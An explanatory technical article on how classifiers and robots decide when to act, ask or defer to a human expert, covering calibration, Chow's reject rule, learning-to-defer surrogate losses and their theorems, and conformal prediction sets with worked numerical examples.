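# Conformal prediction and learning to defer: how AI systems decide when to ask a human

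## When a system should act, ask or hand over a decision

Conformal prediction and learning to defer are two families of statistical methods for deciding when an AI system should involve a person. Both start with a system that chooses from a list of options, such as diagnoses for an X-ray, verdicts on a social media post, or the next movement of a robot arm. By default, the system picks an option for every case, even when it has little information to support the choice. Learning to defer trains the system together with a rule that sends some cases to a human expert. Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a list of plausible options, using a cut-off set so that, over many cases, the list contains the right answer at a rate the user has chosen. If the list has more than one option, the system can ask a person.

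*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who tells a household robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter. The user means the plastic bowl but has not said so, and the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire.

The robot can act by picking up whichever bowl has the higher score. It can ask ("the metal bowl or the plastic one?") and then carry out the answer. Or it can defer, leaving the choice to the user. Asking and deferring are easy to confuse because both take up a person's time. After asking, though, the system still acts, and it can combine the answer with other information it has. After a deferral, the person's decision stands, right or wrong. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) uses content moderation on Facebook and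 similar platforms, a working case of deferral, to motivate its method. An algorithm filters the posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate, and human moderators review the rest and decide what to do with them.

(The older literature speaks of "rejecting" a case or "abstaining" from it. That means only that the system withholds its answer, and it leaves open what happens next.)

### Confidence scores and calibration

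To choose among these responses a system needs some measure of its own doubt. Neural networks that classify things supply one as a matter of course. The last layer of the network produces a number for each option, known as a logit, and a formula called the softmax turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into scores:

score of option i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

The scores are positive and add up to 1, so they look like probabilities, and the largest usually serves as the system's confidence. If the plastic bowl has a logit of 1.5 and the metal bowl a logit of 0, their scores are 0.82 and 0.18.

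The softmax formula keeps its values between 0 and 1, but it does not guarantee that 0.82 is the probability that the plastic bowl is right. For this reason, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) call softmax values "pseudoprobabilities" in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. Confidence is *calibrated* when it matches how often predictions are correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8. If that confidence is calibrated, about 80 of them should be correct. Perfect calibration requires this match at every level of confidence.

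Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their day failed this test, and that older ones had done better. On a standard set of images, a small five-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence ran well ahead of its accuracy. Their explanation turns on how training works. Training penalises a network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the penalty by pushing its confidence higher, and it does. In one training run this overfitting of the probabilities coincided with a fall in test error from 29% to 27%, so the network gained accuracy at the expense of honest probabilities. (They were careful to say that they could not claim causality for the features of network design that they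 associated with the problem.)

*Temperature scaling* is a simple repair that often works. It divides every logit by the same number, which the developer fits on labelled cases that the network did not train on. Dividing the bowls' logits by 2 gives 0.75 and 0, which lowers the plastic bowl's score from 0.82 to 0.68 and raises the other bowl's to 0.32. The plastic bowl still ranks first, so accuracy does not change.

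The 2017 finding does not hold for all models. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues measured 180 image models from 16 families and found that several newer families were both highly accurate and well calibrated. Calibration still tended to worsen when they corrupted the images with blur and similar defects, though more slowly in the best families. Calibration therefore depends on the model and the data, so a developer has to measure it.

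Calibration is also not enough to identify the cases that a person should see. A system that reports a confidence of 0.8 on every case and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for choosing between cases because they are all the same.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow (1957) worked out how confident a machine that reads printed characters should be before it identifies a character rather than rejecting it. He assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. Highleyman (1962), who credited Chow with the general solution, described the simple scheme that most later work uses. It assigns a fixed loss to a wrong answer, a smaller fixed loss to a rejection, and none to a correct answer. Chow (1970) later studied the trade-off between errors and rejections.

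In its present form, which Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, set out, an error costs 1 and abstaining costs c. Suppose the best option is right with probability p. Answering then has an expected cost of 1 − p, since that is the chance of an error, while abstaining costs c whatever happens. Answering is worthwhile if 1 − p is no greater than c, or in other words if

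p ≥ 1 − c.

With c = 0.3 the threshold is 0.7. At a confidence of 0.9, answering has an expected loss of 0.1, which is less than 0.3, so the system answers. At 0.6 the expected loss is 0.4, so the system should abstain. At exactly 0.7 the two losses are equal and the system can do either, though the version in Charoenphakdee and colleagues abstains.

The number c reflects how much the operator values a person's attention. An operator who sets it at 0.3 considers ten interruptions as bad as three errors. Charoenphakdee and colleagues, like most of the field, assume that c is below 0.5. With only two options, the more likely one has a probability of at least 0.5, so choosing it carries at most a 0.5 chance of error, and abstaining cannot reduce the expected loss if c is 0.5 or more.

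In the earlier example of the two bowls, the raw confidence in the plastic bowl was 0.82, which is above 0.7, so the robot acts. After temperature scaling it was 0.68, so the robot stops. The bowls and the network are the same in both cases, so the decision depended entirely on whether somebody had corrected the scores. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) makes the general point that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities it uses contain errors. If a system reports 0.8 on cases that it gets right only 60% of the time, the rule with c = 0.3 makes it answer them all, with an expected loss of 0.4 per case, when abstaining would have meant a loss of 0.3. The paper proposes using a separate threshold for each class of answer.

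Charoenphakdee and colleagues observe that the rule does not require exact probabilities, only the best option and whether its probability is above or below the threshold. If c is 0.2, a system makes the same decision whether it estimates that probability at 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above the threshold. Miscalibration does harm near the threshold, where a small error can change the decision.

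A more serious limitation is that every error is assigned the same loss, although putting the metal bowl in the microwave is much worse than fetching the wrong drink. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the version that allows for this, in which the system abstains when the expected loss of its best answer exceeds c. If a wrong bowl has a loss of 10 instead of 1, the expected loss even at a confidence of 0.95 is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and the robot should not proceed on its own.

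### Selective classification

Sometimes nobody can set c, because there is no agreed way to weigh, for example, a missed tumour against minutes of a radiologist's time. *Selective classification* doesn't require c. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the term for classification with an option to reject, and studied the trade-off between the share of cases a classifier answers and its accuracy on them. In one form, the operator limits how often the system may abstain and seeks the fewest errors on the remaining cases. In another, the operator sets a tolerable error rate and the system rejects as many cases as it must to stay within it. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied this second form to large networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*.

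Franc and colleagues proved that these formulations and Chow's lead to the same kind of strategy. The system ranks cases by expected loss, answers those on the safe side of a cut-off and abstains on the others, with some provision for ties. Only the place of the cut-off differs. Take ten cases with calibrated confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50:

| What the operator fixes | Cases answered | Lowest confidence answered | Expected error rate on answered cases |
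|---|---|---|---|
| Price of abstaining, c = 0.3 | 6 | 0.75 | 14% |
| Abstain on at most 20% of cases | 8 | 0.60 | 20% |
| At most 10% errors among answers | 4 | 0.85 | 10% |

The choice between a fixed penalty for abstaining and a fixed limit on abstentions matters most when cases get harder. With a fixed penalty, the system sends more cases to the expert, while with a fixed limit it sends the same number and makes more errors.

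This literature uses "coverage" for the share of cases that a system answers, whereas in conformal prediction it means how often a set of options contains the correct one.

### Where the two families come from

Learning to defer grew out of dissatisfaction with the constant c. In *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) trace the line from Chow through selective classification and object that a constant ignores the quality of the expert who takes over. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, account for that quality in training. Their model either makes a prediction or outputs PASS, which sends the case to an outside decision-maker, and the training objective counts the decision-maker's errors on those cases as errors of the whole system. They imagine a model for detecting skin cancer that does badly on non-pigmented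 melanoma. A rule based on the model's confidence alone would pass such cases to the doctor. But if the model is right on 60% of them and the doctor on 50%, the model should answer despite its low confidence. Chow's setting is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same on every input. Mozannar and Sontag later derived the optimal general rule, which compares the classifier's chance of being right with the expert's.

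Conformal prediction has a separate origin, which Hullman and colleagues credit to Vladimir Vovk, Alex Gammerman and Glenn Shafer, whose book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* appeared in 2005. The method works whether or not a model's scores are calibrated. It uses held-out cases with known answers to compute how low the score of the correct answer tends to fall, and on a new case it keeps every option that scores above that level. If the new case is like the held-out ones (the theorem has an exact condition), the resulting set contains the correct answer with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is the miss rate the user allows. The method does not require a person, but Ren and colleagues used it to decide when a robot should ask for help. Their robot acts if the set holds a single option and otherwise asks the user to choose.

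### Doubts about facts and doubts about values

The choice between a metal bowl and a plastic bowl for the microwave is a case of *factual ambiguity*, because evidence can settle which one is safe. The metal bowl is a hazard in that microwave regardless of anyone's opinion, and the robot could learn this from a manual, a closer look at the bowl, or the user. The robot also has to work out which bowl the user means, but hardly anyone means the dangerous one, so knowing which bowl is safe usually answers that question too.

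Suppose instead that both bowls are plastic and safe, but the user prefers the blue one for soup and has never said so. Inspecting the bowls won't reveal her preference, but she can state it if asked, and a record of her past choices would also be evidence. Ren and colleagues included this kind of uncertainty in their experiments. In one task, the instruction was to put a yellow block next to a green bowl, and the user had an unstated preference about which side. In another, the robot sorted food for a simulated person with strong tastes that had been only partly described to it. If the user doesn't mind which bowl she gets, asking only wastes her time. Ren and colleagues discuss a request for a soda where either the Coke or the Sprite on the table is acceptable. For such tasks, they require only that the set of options contain at least one acceptable choice.

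Suppose the user asks the robot to clear out a cupboard, and in it is a box of letters from her dead father. She would throw them away, her brother would keep them, and an aunt remembers the father saying that nobody should ever read them. All three may know exactly what the letters contain and still disagree about what to do. This is *value-laden ambiguity*, or doubt about what is wanted or right, on which informed people may differ. A new fact can narrow it, such as a will that leaves the papers to the brother, so a single case may contain both kinds of doubt. The robot can ask the user and do what she says, or leave the box for her to deal with, and in many households that would be sensible. But because the three disagree, choosing whom to ask largely decides what happens to the letters.

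A confidence score does not distinguish these situations. A system could give two options 0.5 each whether it is choosing between the metal and plastic bowls, the two plastic bowls, the Coke and the Sprite, or keeping and discarding the letters. With c = 0.3, Chow's rule has it abstain in all four cases. Calibration has a similar limit, because checking that a system is right 80 times in 100 requires a record of the right answers. Somebody can compile that record for the bowls, but for the letters it would contain whatever one relative told the person collecting the data. A system could match that record 95 times in 100 without giving the brother any reason to agree.

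## What has been proved about learning to defer

To train a system to defer, a developer needs the label and the expert's decision for each training case. Mozannar and Sontag built their theory on such records, treating the label as the truth and counting the expert as wrong whenever the two differ. Their results therefore suit the metal and plastic bowls better than the box of letters.

### The system loss and the optimal rule

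Let x stand for what the system can see of a case, y for the label and m for the expert's decision. A classifier h gives the answer h(x). A rejector r gives 0 if the system should answer and 1 if it should defer. The *system loss* is the average over cases of

[h(x) ≠ y] · (1 − r(x)) + [m ≠ y] · r(x)

where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. A case that the system answers adds the classifier's error, and a case that it defers adds the expert's. The average is the error rate of the two as a team.

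The rule that minimises this loss takes only a few lines to derive. The rejector can decide separately for each x, so it is enough to find the cheaper choice for one x at a time. If the system answers, it should pick the most probable class. Call the probability of that class p, so that answering has an expected loss of 1 − p. If the expert is right on such cases with probability e, deferring has an expected loss of 1 − e. The system should therefore defer when

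p ≤ e.

Suppose the classifier's best answer has a 0.70 probability of being correct and the expert is right on 80% of similar cases. The system should defer, because this lowers the expected loss from 0.30 to 0.20. If the probabilities are instead 0.55 for the classifier and 0.50 for the expert, the system should answer despite its low confidence, as in the melanoma example of Madras and colleagues.

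Chow's rule, with its fixed penalty c for every abstention, cannot make both of these decisions. It needs a threshold 1 − c above 0.70 to defer the first case, but no higher than 0.55 to keep the second. With c = 0.35 it makes the wrong decision in both cases, and the average loss over the two rises from 0.325 to 0.40.

The probability e depends only on the system's input x. A radiologist may also know the patient's history, and e averages over that history. This extra information is how an expert can beat even the best possible classifier that uses only x. Mozannar and Sontag also allow a penalty for using the expert's time. With a penalty of 0.15, deferring the first case would have an expected loss of 0.35, so the system should answer it instead of deferring.

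### Training on a substitute loss

Nobody knows p and e in advance, so the developer has to learn the classifier and the rejector from the records. Neural network training can't directly minimize the system loss on those records, because that loss counts errors. Networks learn by small adjustments, each in the direction that lowers the loss. A small adjustment usually leaves the error count unchanged and occasionally flips an answer, which changes the count by one, so training has no slope to follow.

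The missing slope is not the only difficulty. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied the simplest version of the problem, with two classes and with a classifier and a rejector that each divide the cases by a straight line (or a flat surface, when there are many features). They proved that even when some pair of lines makes no errors, no algorithm that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time is sure to find a pair even slightly better than coin-flipping, unless two categories of computational problem, NP and RP, are the same, which few computer scientists believe. Without deferral, an algorithm can find a perfect line in polynomial time if one exists.

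Their proof assumes an expert who always answers "no". The system then outputs "yes" only when the classifier outputs "yes" and the rejector does not defer to the expert. These cases form a region bounded by two lines, and Khot and Saket had already shown that learning such regions is hard.

Developers therefore minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that stands in for the system loss. A surrogate is *consistent* if the functions that minimise it, out of all possible functions, also minimise the system loss. Mozannar and Sontag found the first consistent surrogate for deferral with more than two classes. It treats deferral as an extra class. A network for K classes gets K + 1 outputs, and the softmax turns them into shares s₁, …, s_K and s_defer that add up to 1. The loss on a case with label y is

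−log s_y − [m = y] · log s_defer

The first term is the usual training loss for a classifier. The second term applies only if the expert was right, and it falls as the share assigned to deferral rises.

To see why this works, take all the cases with the same x. Class i is the label with probability pᵢ, and the expert is right with probability e, so the expected loss is

−p₁ log s₁ − … − p_K log s_K − e · log s_defer

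The weights in this sum add up to 1 + e, and the sum is smallest when the shares are proportional to the weights:

sᵢ = pᵢ / (1 + e) and s_defer = e / (1 + e).

All the shares have the same denominator, so deferral has the largest share exactly when e is at least as large as every pᵢ, which is the optimal rule. In the first example above, the best class gets 0.70 / 1.80 = 0.39 and deferral gets 0.80 / 1.80 = 0.44, so the system defers. In the second, the best class gets 0.37 and deferral gets 0.33, so the system answers.

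Because one network does both jobs, the method can also work with less data. Mozannar and Sontag tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was perfect on five classes and guessed on the rest. The combined system reached 70.12% accuracy with 2,000 training images. A rival method, which trains a classifier and a model of the expert separately and then compares their confidence, reached 62.33%.

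### What consistency promises

Consistency means that if the data were unlimited, the model could represent any function, and training found the true minimum of the surrogate, the system would divide cases between classifier and expert in the best possible way. It does not bound the error rate of a deployed system. Even the best possible division may have a high error rate. For example, if p is 0.55 and e is 0.60 on every case, the optimal rule defers every case and errs 40% of the time. The guarantee also applies only to the population from which the training cases came, so it does not carry over to a hospital with different patients or a different radiologist.

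Real models cannot represent every function, and Mozannar and Sontag give an example of how this can cause problems. Their classifier can only separate classes with a straight line, and its cases come from a larger and a smaller group. No straight line separates the classes in the larger group, because part of it needs a complicated curved boundary and, in another part, the system's data do not distinguish the classes at all. The expert has other information and classifies every case in that group correctly. In the smaller group, a straight line works well.

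A developer who first trains the classifier to be as accurate as possible on everybody will probably get a line that doesn't separate the classes in either group. Sending the larger group to the expert and fitting the line to the smaller one would work better. The classifier would do badly on most people, but the expert would handle those cases, so the classifier and expert together would make far fewer errors.

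Mozannar and Sontag ran 200 simulations of a version of this example, which motivates joint training. Joint training beat separate training by an average of 6.39 percentage points (95% interval 3.71 to 9.06) and did about as well as a system that had the group labels. But they got this gain only after changing the loss. They multiplied its first term by a number α on the cases where the expert was right, and the gain came at α = 0, where the classifier is not trained to fit those cases. At α = 1, which is the loss in the theorem, joint training only matched separate training. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) points out that α = 1 is the only value with a proof of consistency.

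There are also theorems that do bound the error rate, for a limited number of cases. Mozannar and colleagues wrote the straight-line problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that commercial software can solve exactly at moderate sizes. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error on new cases from the same population exceeds the error on the N training cases by at most

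((K₁ + K₂) · d · √(2 log d) + 10 · √(log(2/δ))) / √(N · expert's error rate)

where d is the number of features, and K₁ and K₂ limit the size of the weights in the classifier and the rejector. Take 30 features, both limits equal to 1, δ = 0.05, 1,000 training cases and an expert who errs on 20% of them. The bound then allows an excess of about 12, although an error rate cannot be higher than 1. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take more than 15 million cases. (A better expert makes the bound looser, presumably because the rejector can learn where the expert fails only from recorded failures.) In practice the program did much better than this. On 1,000 simulated cases where the best possible pair of lines had a test error of 7.5%, it reached 11.2%, against 21.4% for the surrogate of Mozannar and Sontag.

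### Repairs to the surrogate

The 2020 surrogate can also give invalid probability estimates, even when its decisions are correct. At the optimum, the deferral share s_defer equals e / (1 + e), so a developer can estimate e by computing s_defer / (1 − s_defer). Because e is a probability, s_defer should be at most 1/2, but the softmax allows any share up to 1. A share of 0.6, for example, gives an estimate of 1.5.

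Verma and Nalisnick checked how often this happens by training a network on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the others. On 39.4% of the 10,000 test images, the estimated probability that the expert was right exceeded 1. Rounding these values down to 1 made the expert seem certain to be right on those images, though the expert was wrong at least a quarter of the time on every class. After rounding, the estimates were still off by 7.58 percentage points on average.

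Their remedy replaces the single softmax with a separate yes-or-no question for each output. One output estimates whether the case belongs to class 1, another whether it belongs to class 2, and the last whether the expert is right. A logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−score)), keeps each estimate between 0 and 1. They proved that this *one-vs-all* loss is consistent too, and in the same experiment it cut the average gap to 3.01 points. On pictures of skin lesions, with a second network playing the expert, its estimates of the expert's risk of error were also much closer to the truth. The price is that the class probabilities no longer add up to 1, so only the one for the most likely class is usable. (Cao and colleagues later kept the softmax and altered its form so that it gives valid probabilities.)

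Consistent losses can also *underfit*, meaning that the trained model fits even its own training data poorly. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) cites several findings of this. The formula for the shares suggests one reason, which is that classification becomes a small part of what the network has to learn as experts are added. If the label is certain, the ideal share for the correct class is 1 in ordinary training. It drops to 1/2 with an expert who is always right, and to 1/10 with nine such experts who each have their own output.

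For the two-group example, the more pressing need was a guarantee that holds when the model can draw only straight lines. Mozannar and Sontag had already defined one, *realizable consistency*. Suppose that some classifier and rejector within the chosen family make no errors as a team. Minimising a realizable-consistent surrogate over that family must then find such a pair. Mozannar and colleagues proved that the 2020 surrogate fails this test and proposed one that passes:

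−2 · log( s_y + [m = y] · s_defer )

Where the expert was right, the new loss lets the network split its weight between the label and deferral in any proportion without extra penalty. The older loss penalised the network for not fitting the label even on cases that it would defer. In simulations where a perfect pair of lines existed, the new loss and the exact program came close to zero error, while none of the earlier methods tested did. On the harder simulation above, where no pair was perfect, the new loss had an error of 17.8%, between the two figures given there.

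Despite the guarantee, training can in principle settle in a local minimum that is not the best one, because the new loss is not convex. A convex loss with the same guarantee would contradict the hardness proof. A classifier trained only to complement the expert may also do very badly on the cases it defers, which matters if the expert becomes unavailable. Mozannar and colleagues offer an extra loss term that trains the classifier on all the labels, but with this term the loss is no longer realizable consistent.

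They could not settle whether their surrogate was also consistent in the original sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is, and that it belongs to a larger family of losses with both properties. They also bounded the error that imperfect training can cause. If the model can represent any function and the surrogate loss is within u of its minimum, the system's error rate is within √(2u) of the best possible. A gap of 0.02 in the surrogate therefore guarantees only that the error rate is within 20 percentage points of the best, and guaranteeing 2 points requires a gap of 0.0002.

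The practical gains were small. Mao, Mohri and Zhong compared six losses, some with both guarantees and some with only one, on three real datasets: offensive tweets, predictions of whether defendants would reoffend, and CIFAR-10H, which adds human annotations to the CIFAR-10 test images.

| Data | Accuracy of the team, lowest to highest of six losses | Share of cases the system answered, lowest to highest |
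|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 91.6% to 92.2% | 45% to 59% |
| Reoffending | 66.0% to 66.8% | 48% to 70% |
| CIFAR-10H | 96.3% to 96.8% | 64% to 77% |

The differences in accuracy are mostly no larger than the variation between repeated runs, but the share of cases sent to people varies much more. On the reoffending data, one loss sent 30% of the cases to people and another sent 52%, with almost the same accuracy. When the classifier and the expert are about equally good on a case, the system loss is about the same whichever one decides. A theory based on that loss therefore leaves the number of deferred cases largely undetermined, unless the loss includes a penalty for deferring.

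### Fixed classifiers and several experts

Joint training requires retraining the classifier, which developers often can't do with a large model that somebody else built. *Two-stage* methods leave the classifier unchanged and train only the part that routes cases. They can also handle several experts by treating the classifier as one more option for the router. The best router picks the option with the lowest expected loss, which combines the option's chance of error and its fee.

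For example, suppose the classifier is right with probability 0.70 at no charge, a general practitioner with probability 0.80 for a fee of 0.02, and a specialist with probability 0.90 for a fee of 0.15. The expected costs are 0.30, 0.22 and 0.25, so the case goes to the general practitioner even though the specialist is more accurate.

Montreuil and colleagues prove a guarantee for a router of this kind, again with a square root. If the surrogate loss is within u of its minimum, the expected cost is within 2√(Cu) of the best possible, where C is the largest possible cost. But a fixed classifier cannot specialise in the smaller group, so the two-group problem still occurs. Mao, Mohri and Zhong add that the losses proposed in 2023 for two-stage training have the realizable guarantee when deferral has a constant cost, but not when the cost is the expert's error.

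### Records, fatigue and queues

Most of the theory so far assumes that the expert has decided every training case, which is expensive. For chest X-rays, Mozannar and colleagues suggest taking the label from a consensus of three or more radiologists and the expert's decision from a radiologist outside that group, so each image needs at least four readings.

Mozannar and Sontag used human annotations for only 5,000 images. They trained a model to predict when an annotator would err, then used it to fill in the missing records for 50,000 more images. The model and annotators together reached 96.29% accuracy, compared with 95.22% for the annotators alone and 95.09% for the method that compares confidence. So partial records can be enough, at least on an easy task where a model can learn the pattern of errors.

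The theory also assumes that experts stay as accurate as they were in the records. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared) was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. The paper also identifies nine CIFAR-10H annotators who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

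The optimal rule changes only in that the probability e acquires a time index, so the system defers at time t when p ≤ e_t. If the classifier's probability is 0.75 and the expert's falls from 0.80 to 0.70 over a morning, the system should defer a case at nine o'clock but answer the same case itself at noon. Estimating e_t is harder. Mou and colleagues feed the expert's recent record of right and wrong decisions into a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one case to the next. They report better accuracy than the standard method on images, X-rays and hate speech, though those tests used simulated experts whose accuracy drifted.

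In use, the system records the expert's results only on deferred cases, and between deferrals it carries the last observed result forward. If it has stopped deferring to a tired radiologist, it gets no new evidence about her performance when she comes back rested from lunch.

Experts can also be busy. The simplest way to allow for this is a cap on the share of deferred cases, which the exact program of Mozannar and colleagues can include. A cap limits the total over all cases, but takes no account of how many are waiting at the moment. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, put the queue into the loss. In their model a language model answers a stream of questions and reports a confidence level with each answer. A wrong answer has a cost, a deferral has a fee, and every question in the queue adds a holding cost in each round. They prove that the system should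 defer when the language model's accuracy at that confidence level is below

1 − (marginal cost of deferring) / (cost of a wrong answer)

where the marginal cost includes the delay that one more question causes for everything behind it.

Suppose, in their formulas, that the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.10 for a deferral and 0.02 for each round of waiting, and that the expert finishes a question in half of the rounds. If the queue is empty when the last question of the day arrives, that question will wait one round on average. The total penalty for deferring it is then 0.12, so the system should defer if its accuracy is below 88%. If nine questions are already waiting, the average wait is 19 rounds, which raises the penalty to 0.48 and lowers the threshold to 52%. An answer that is right 70% of the time would therefore go to the expert when the queue is empty, but straight to the user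 when nine questions are waiting.

The system in this model has to learn its own accuracy as it goes, and again it gets feedback only on the cases it defers, after the expert has worked through the queue. If a few lucky results make a confidence level look reliable, the system will start accepting answers at that level and never discover the mistake. Saketos and colleagues prevent this by using a lower confidence limit as a pessimistic estimate of accuracy, so the system keeps deferring until it has enough evidence to stop. They measure success by *regret*, the total extra loss compared with a policy that knew the accuracies from the start. Over T questions, regret grows no faster than about √T, so the extra loss per question shrinks towards zero. However, they assume that the experts are always right, whereas learning to defer began by comparing a system and an expert who could both be wrong.

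In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) allow experts to make mistakes and the pool of experts to change, as when clinicians come on and off shift. Their system learns only whether the option it chose was right. Over T cases, regret grows at most like T^(2/3), so cutting the average regret per case to a tenth can take a thousand times as many cases. Under a stronger condition on the scores, the bound improves to √T. Both bounds require a linear model that fits the problem about as well as scores chosen separately for each case would.

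They also require the system to pick an option at random occasionally, to learn about those it has rarely chosen. This is harmless when a shop recommends shoes, but in a clinic it would mean sending some patients to an expert the system estimates to be worse. A regret bound averages over all cases, so it does not protect those patients.

The standard theory assumes the expert's information is fixed, but a real system can often add to it by attaching a test result or a document to the case, usually at some cost. Montreuil and colleagues study a system that chooses both the expert and what to show them. The optimal rule finds the lowest-cost source of information for each expert, including the option of adding none, and then chooses the expert with the lowest resulting cost. They prove that a natural surrogate, which multiplies a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the information,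 can lead the system to choose the wrong expert.

In their example, the first expert has an expected cost of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, and the second has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without extra information. But one version of the product loss ranks each expert by twice the square root of the product of the two costs. This gives 0.60 for the first expert and 0.40 for the second, so the system picks the second, which doubles the expected cost. The system makes this choice because of the 0.90, even though nobody would use that option. Montreuil and colleagues fix this with a different loss and give a new proof of consistency.

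## What has been proved about conformal prediction sets

The central theorem of conformal prediction limits how often a prediction set leaves out the label, and it holds for any model, however poor. This is not the same as limiting how often the system does the wrong thing. Few theorems about learning to defer put a useful limit on the error rate of a finished system.

### The procedure

*Split* conformal prediction, the most widely used version, needs a trained model and a calibration set, meaning n labelled cases that the model did not see in training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a simple form of it for classification:

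1. For each calibration case, compute a score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the label. A high score means that the model gave the right answer little confidence.
2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
3. Set the threshold q̂ to the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where ε is the allowed miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case, keep every option whose confidence is at least 1 − q̂.

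With n = 99 and ε = 0.1, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q̂ is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.79, the prediction set for a new case contains every option with a confidence of at least 0.21.

Ren and colleagues use the same cut-off in the microwave example. Their language model gives a confidence of 0.44 to putting the plastic bowl in the microwave and 0.41 to putting the metal one in. Two actions that involve waste bins get 0.08 and 0.03. The set contains both microwave actions, so the robot asks. If the model had given the plastic bowl 0.80 and the metal bowl 0.12, the set would have been a *singleton*, a set with one option, and the robot would have acted.

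With a very small calibration set, the method is still valid but useless. With eight cases and ε = 0.1, q̂ should be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist. By convention, q̂ is then treated as infinite, so every set contains every option. A set can also be empty, for example if the cut-off is 0.60 and no option reaches it.

### Why the sets contain the label

The proof requires one assumption, *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population satisfy this assumption.

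Give the new case the score that it would have if somebody revealed its label. The label is in the prediction set exactly when this score is no greater than q̂. Now put the new score in a single list with the 99 calibration scores. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list (leaving ties aside). It is no greater than the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when it takes one of the lowest 90 places, and the probability of that is 90/100. In general, the probability is

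⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − ε.

This probability is the *coverage* of the sets. The formula uses n + 1 because the new case also takes a place in the list. With 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, the 90th smallest score would give coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%, which is slightly too low. The formula gives the 91st, which raises coverage to 90.1%. If no scores are tied, coverage is never more than 1/(n + 1) above the target.

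The coverage guarantee holds regardless of the model's quality, which affects only the size of the sets. Suppose the model's confidences are random noise and there are five options. Each option then gets into the set about 90% of the time, so the sets have the promised coverage but contain 4.5 options on average, which gives the user almost no information.

The calibration cases must be new to the model. A network tends to be too confident in the labels of cases from its training data, so their calibration scores would be lower than those of new cases, and the ranks would no longer be equally likely. The theorem is also about the labels as given, whoever supplied them.

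A developer is free to choose another score, and the same proof applies. Angelopoulos and Bates report that the simple score above gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard kinds of cases too rarely and easy ones too often. An alternative, *adaptive prediction sets*, ranks the options by confidence and adds up the confidences from the top down to the label. If the metal bowl were the right answer in the example, its score would be 0.44 + 0.41 = 0.85. For a new case, the method takes options from the top until their total reaches q̂. With q̂ = 0.90 the two bowls fall short, so the set would also include the action with a confidence of 0.08. (A further extension, conformal risk control, limits an expected loss instead of the miss rate.)

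### From coverage to completed tasks

Ren and colleagues built their planner, KnowNo, on this theorem. A language model proposes several actions, and the planner adds "an option not listed here". Whenever the prediction set does not contain exactly one option, a person picks the right one from the set, or halts the robot if the right one is missing. If the right one is "an option not listed here", the person supplies the action.

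The paper's first proposition uses coverage to guarantee a rate of task completion. The proposition assumes that exactly one option is right. If the set contains only that option, the robot carries it out. If the set also contains others, the person picks the right one. The robot can therefore fail only when the set leaves out the right option, which happens in at most a fraction ε of cases. With 90% coverage (ε = 0.1), the robot completes at least 90% of tasks.

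This argument assumes that the person always answers correctly. Ren and colleagues build this assumption into their algorithm and acknowledge that their set-up does not consider human error. If the robot asks in 60% of cases and the person picks a wrong option in 5% of those, up to 3% of all tasks fail as a result, and the guarantee falls from 90% to 87%. A person who approves whatever is at the top of the list could cause many more failures.

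The proposition also assumes that the text given to the language model fully describes the scene and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. The proposition still holds if the robot picks the plastic bowl and then drops it, even though the task fails.

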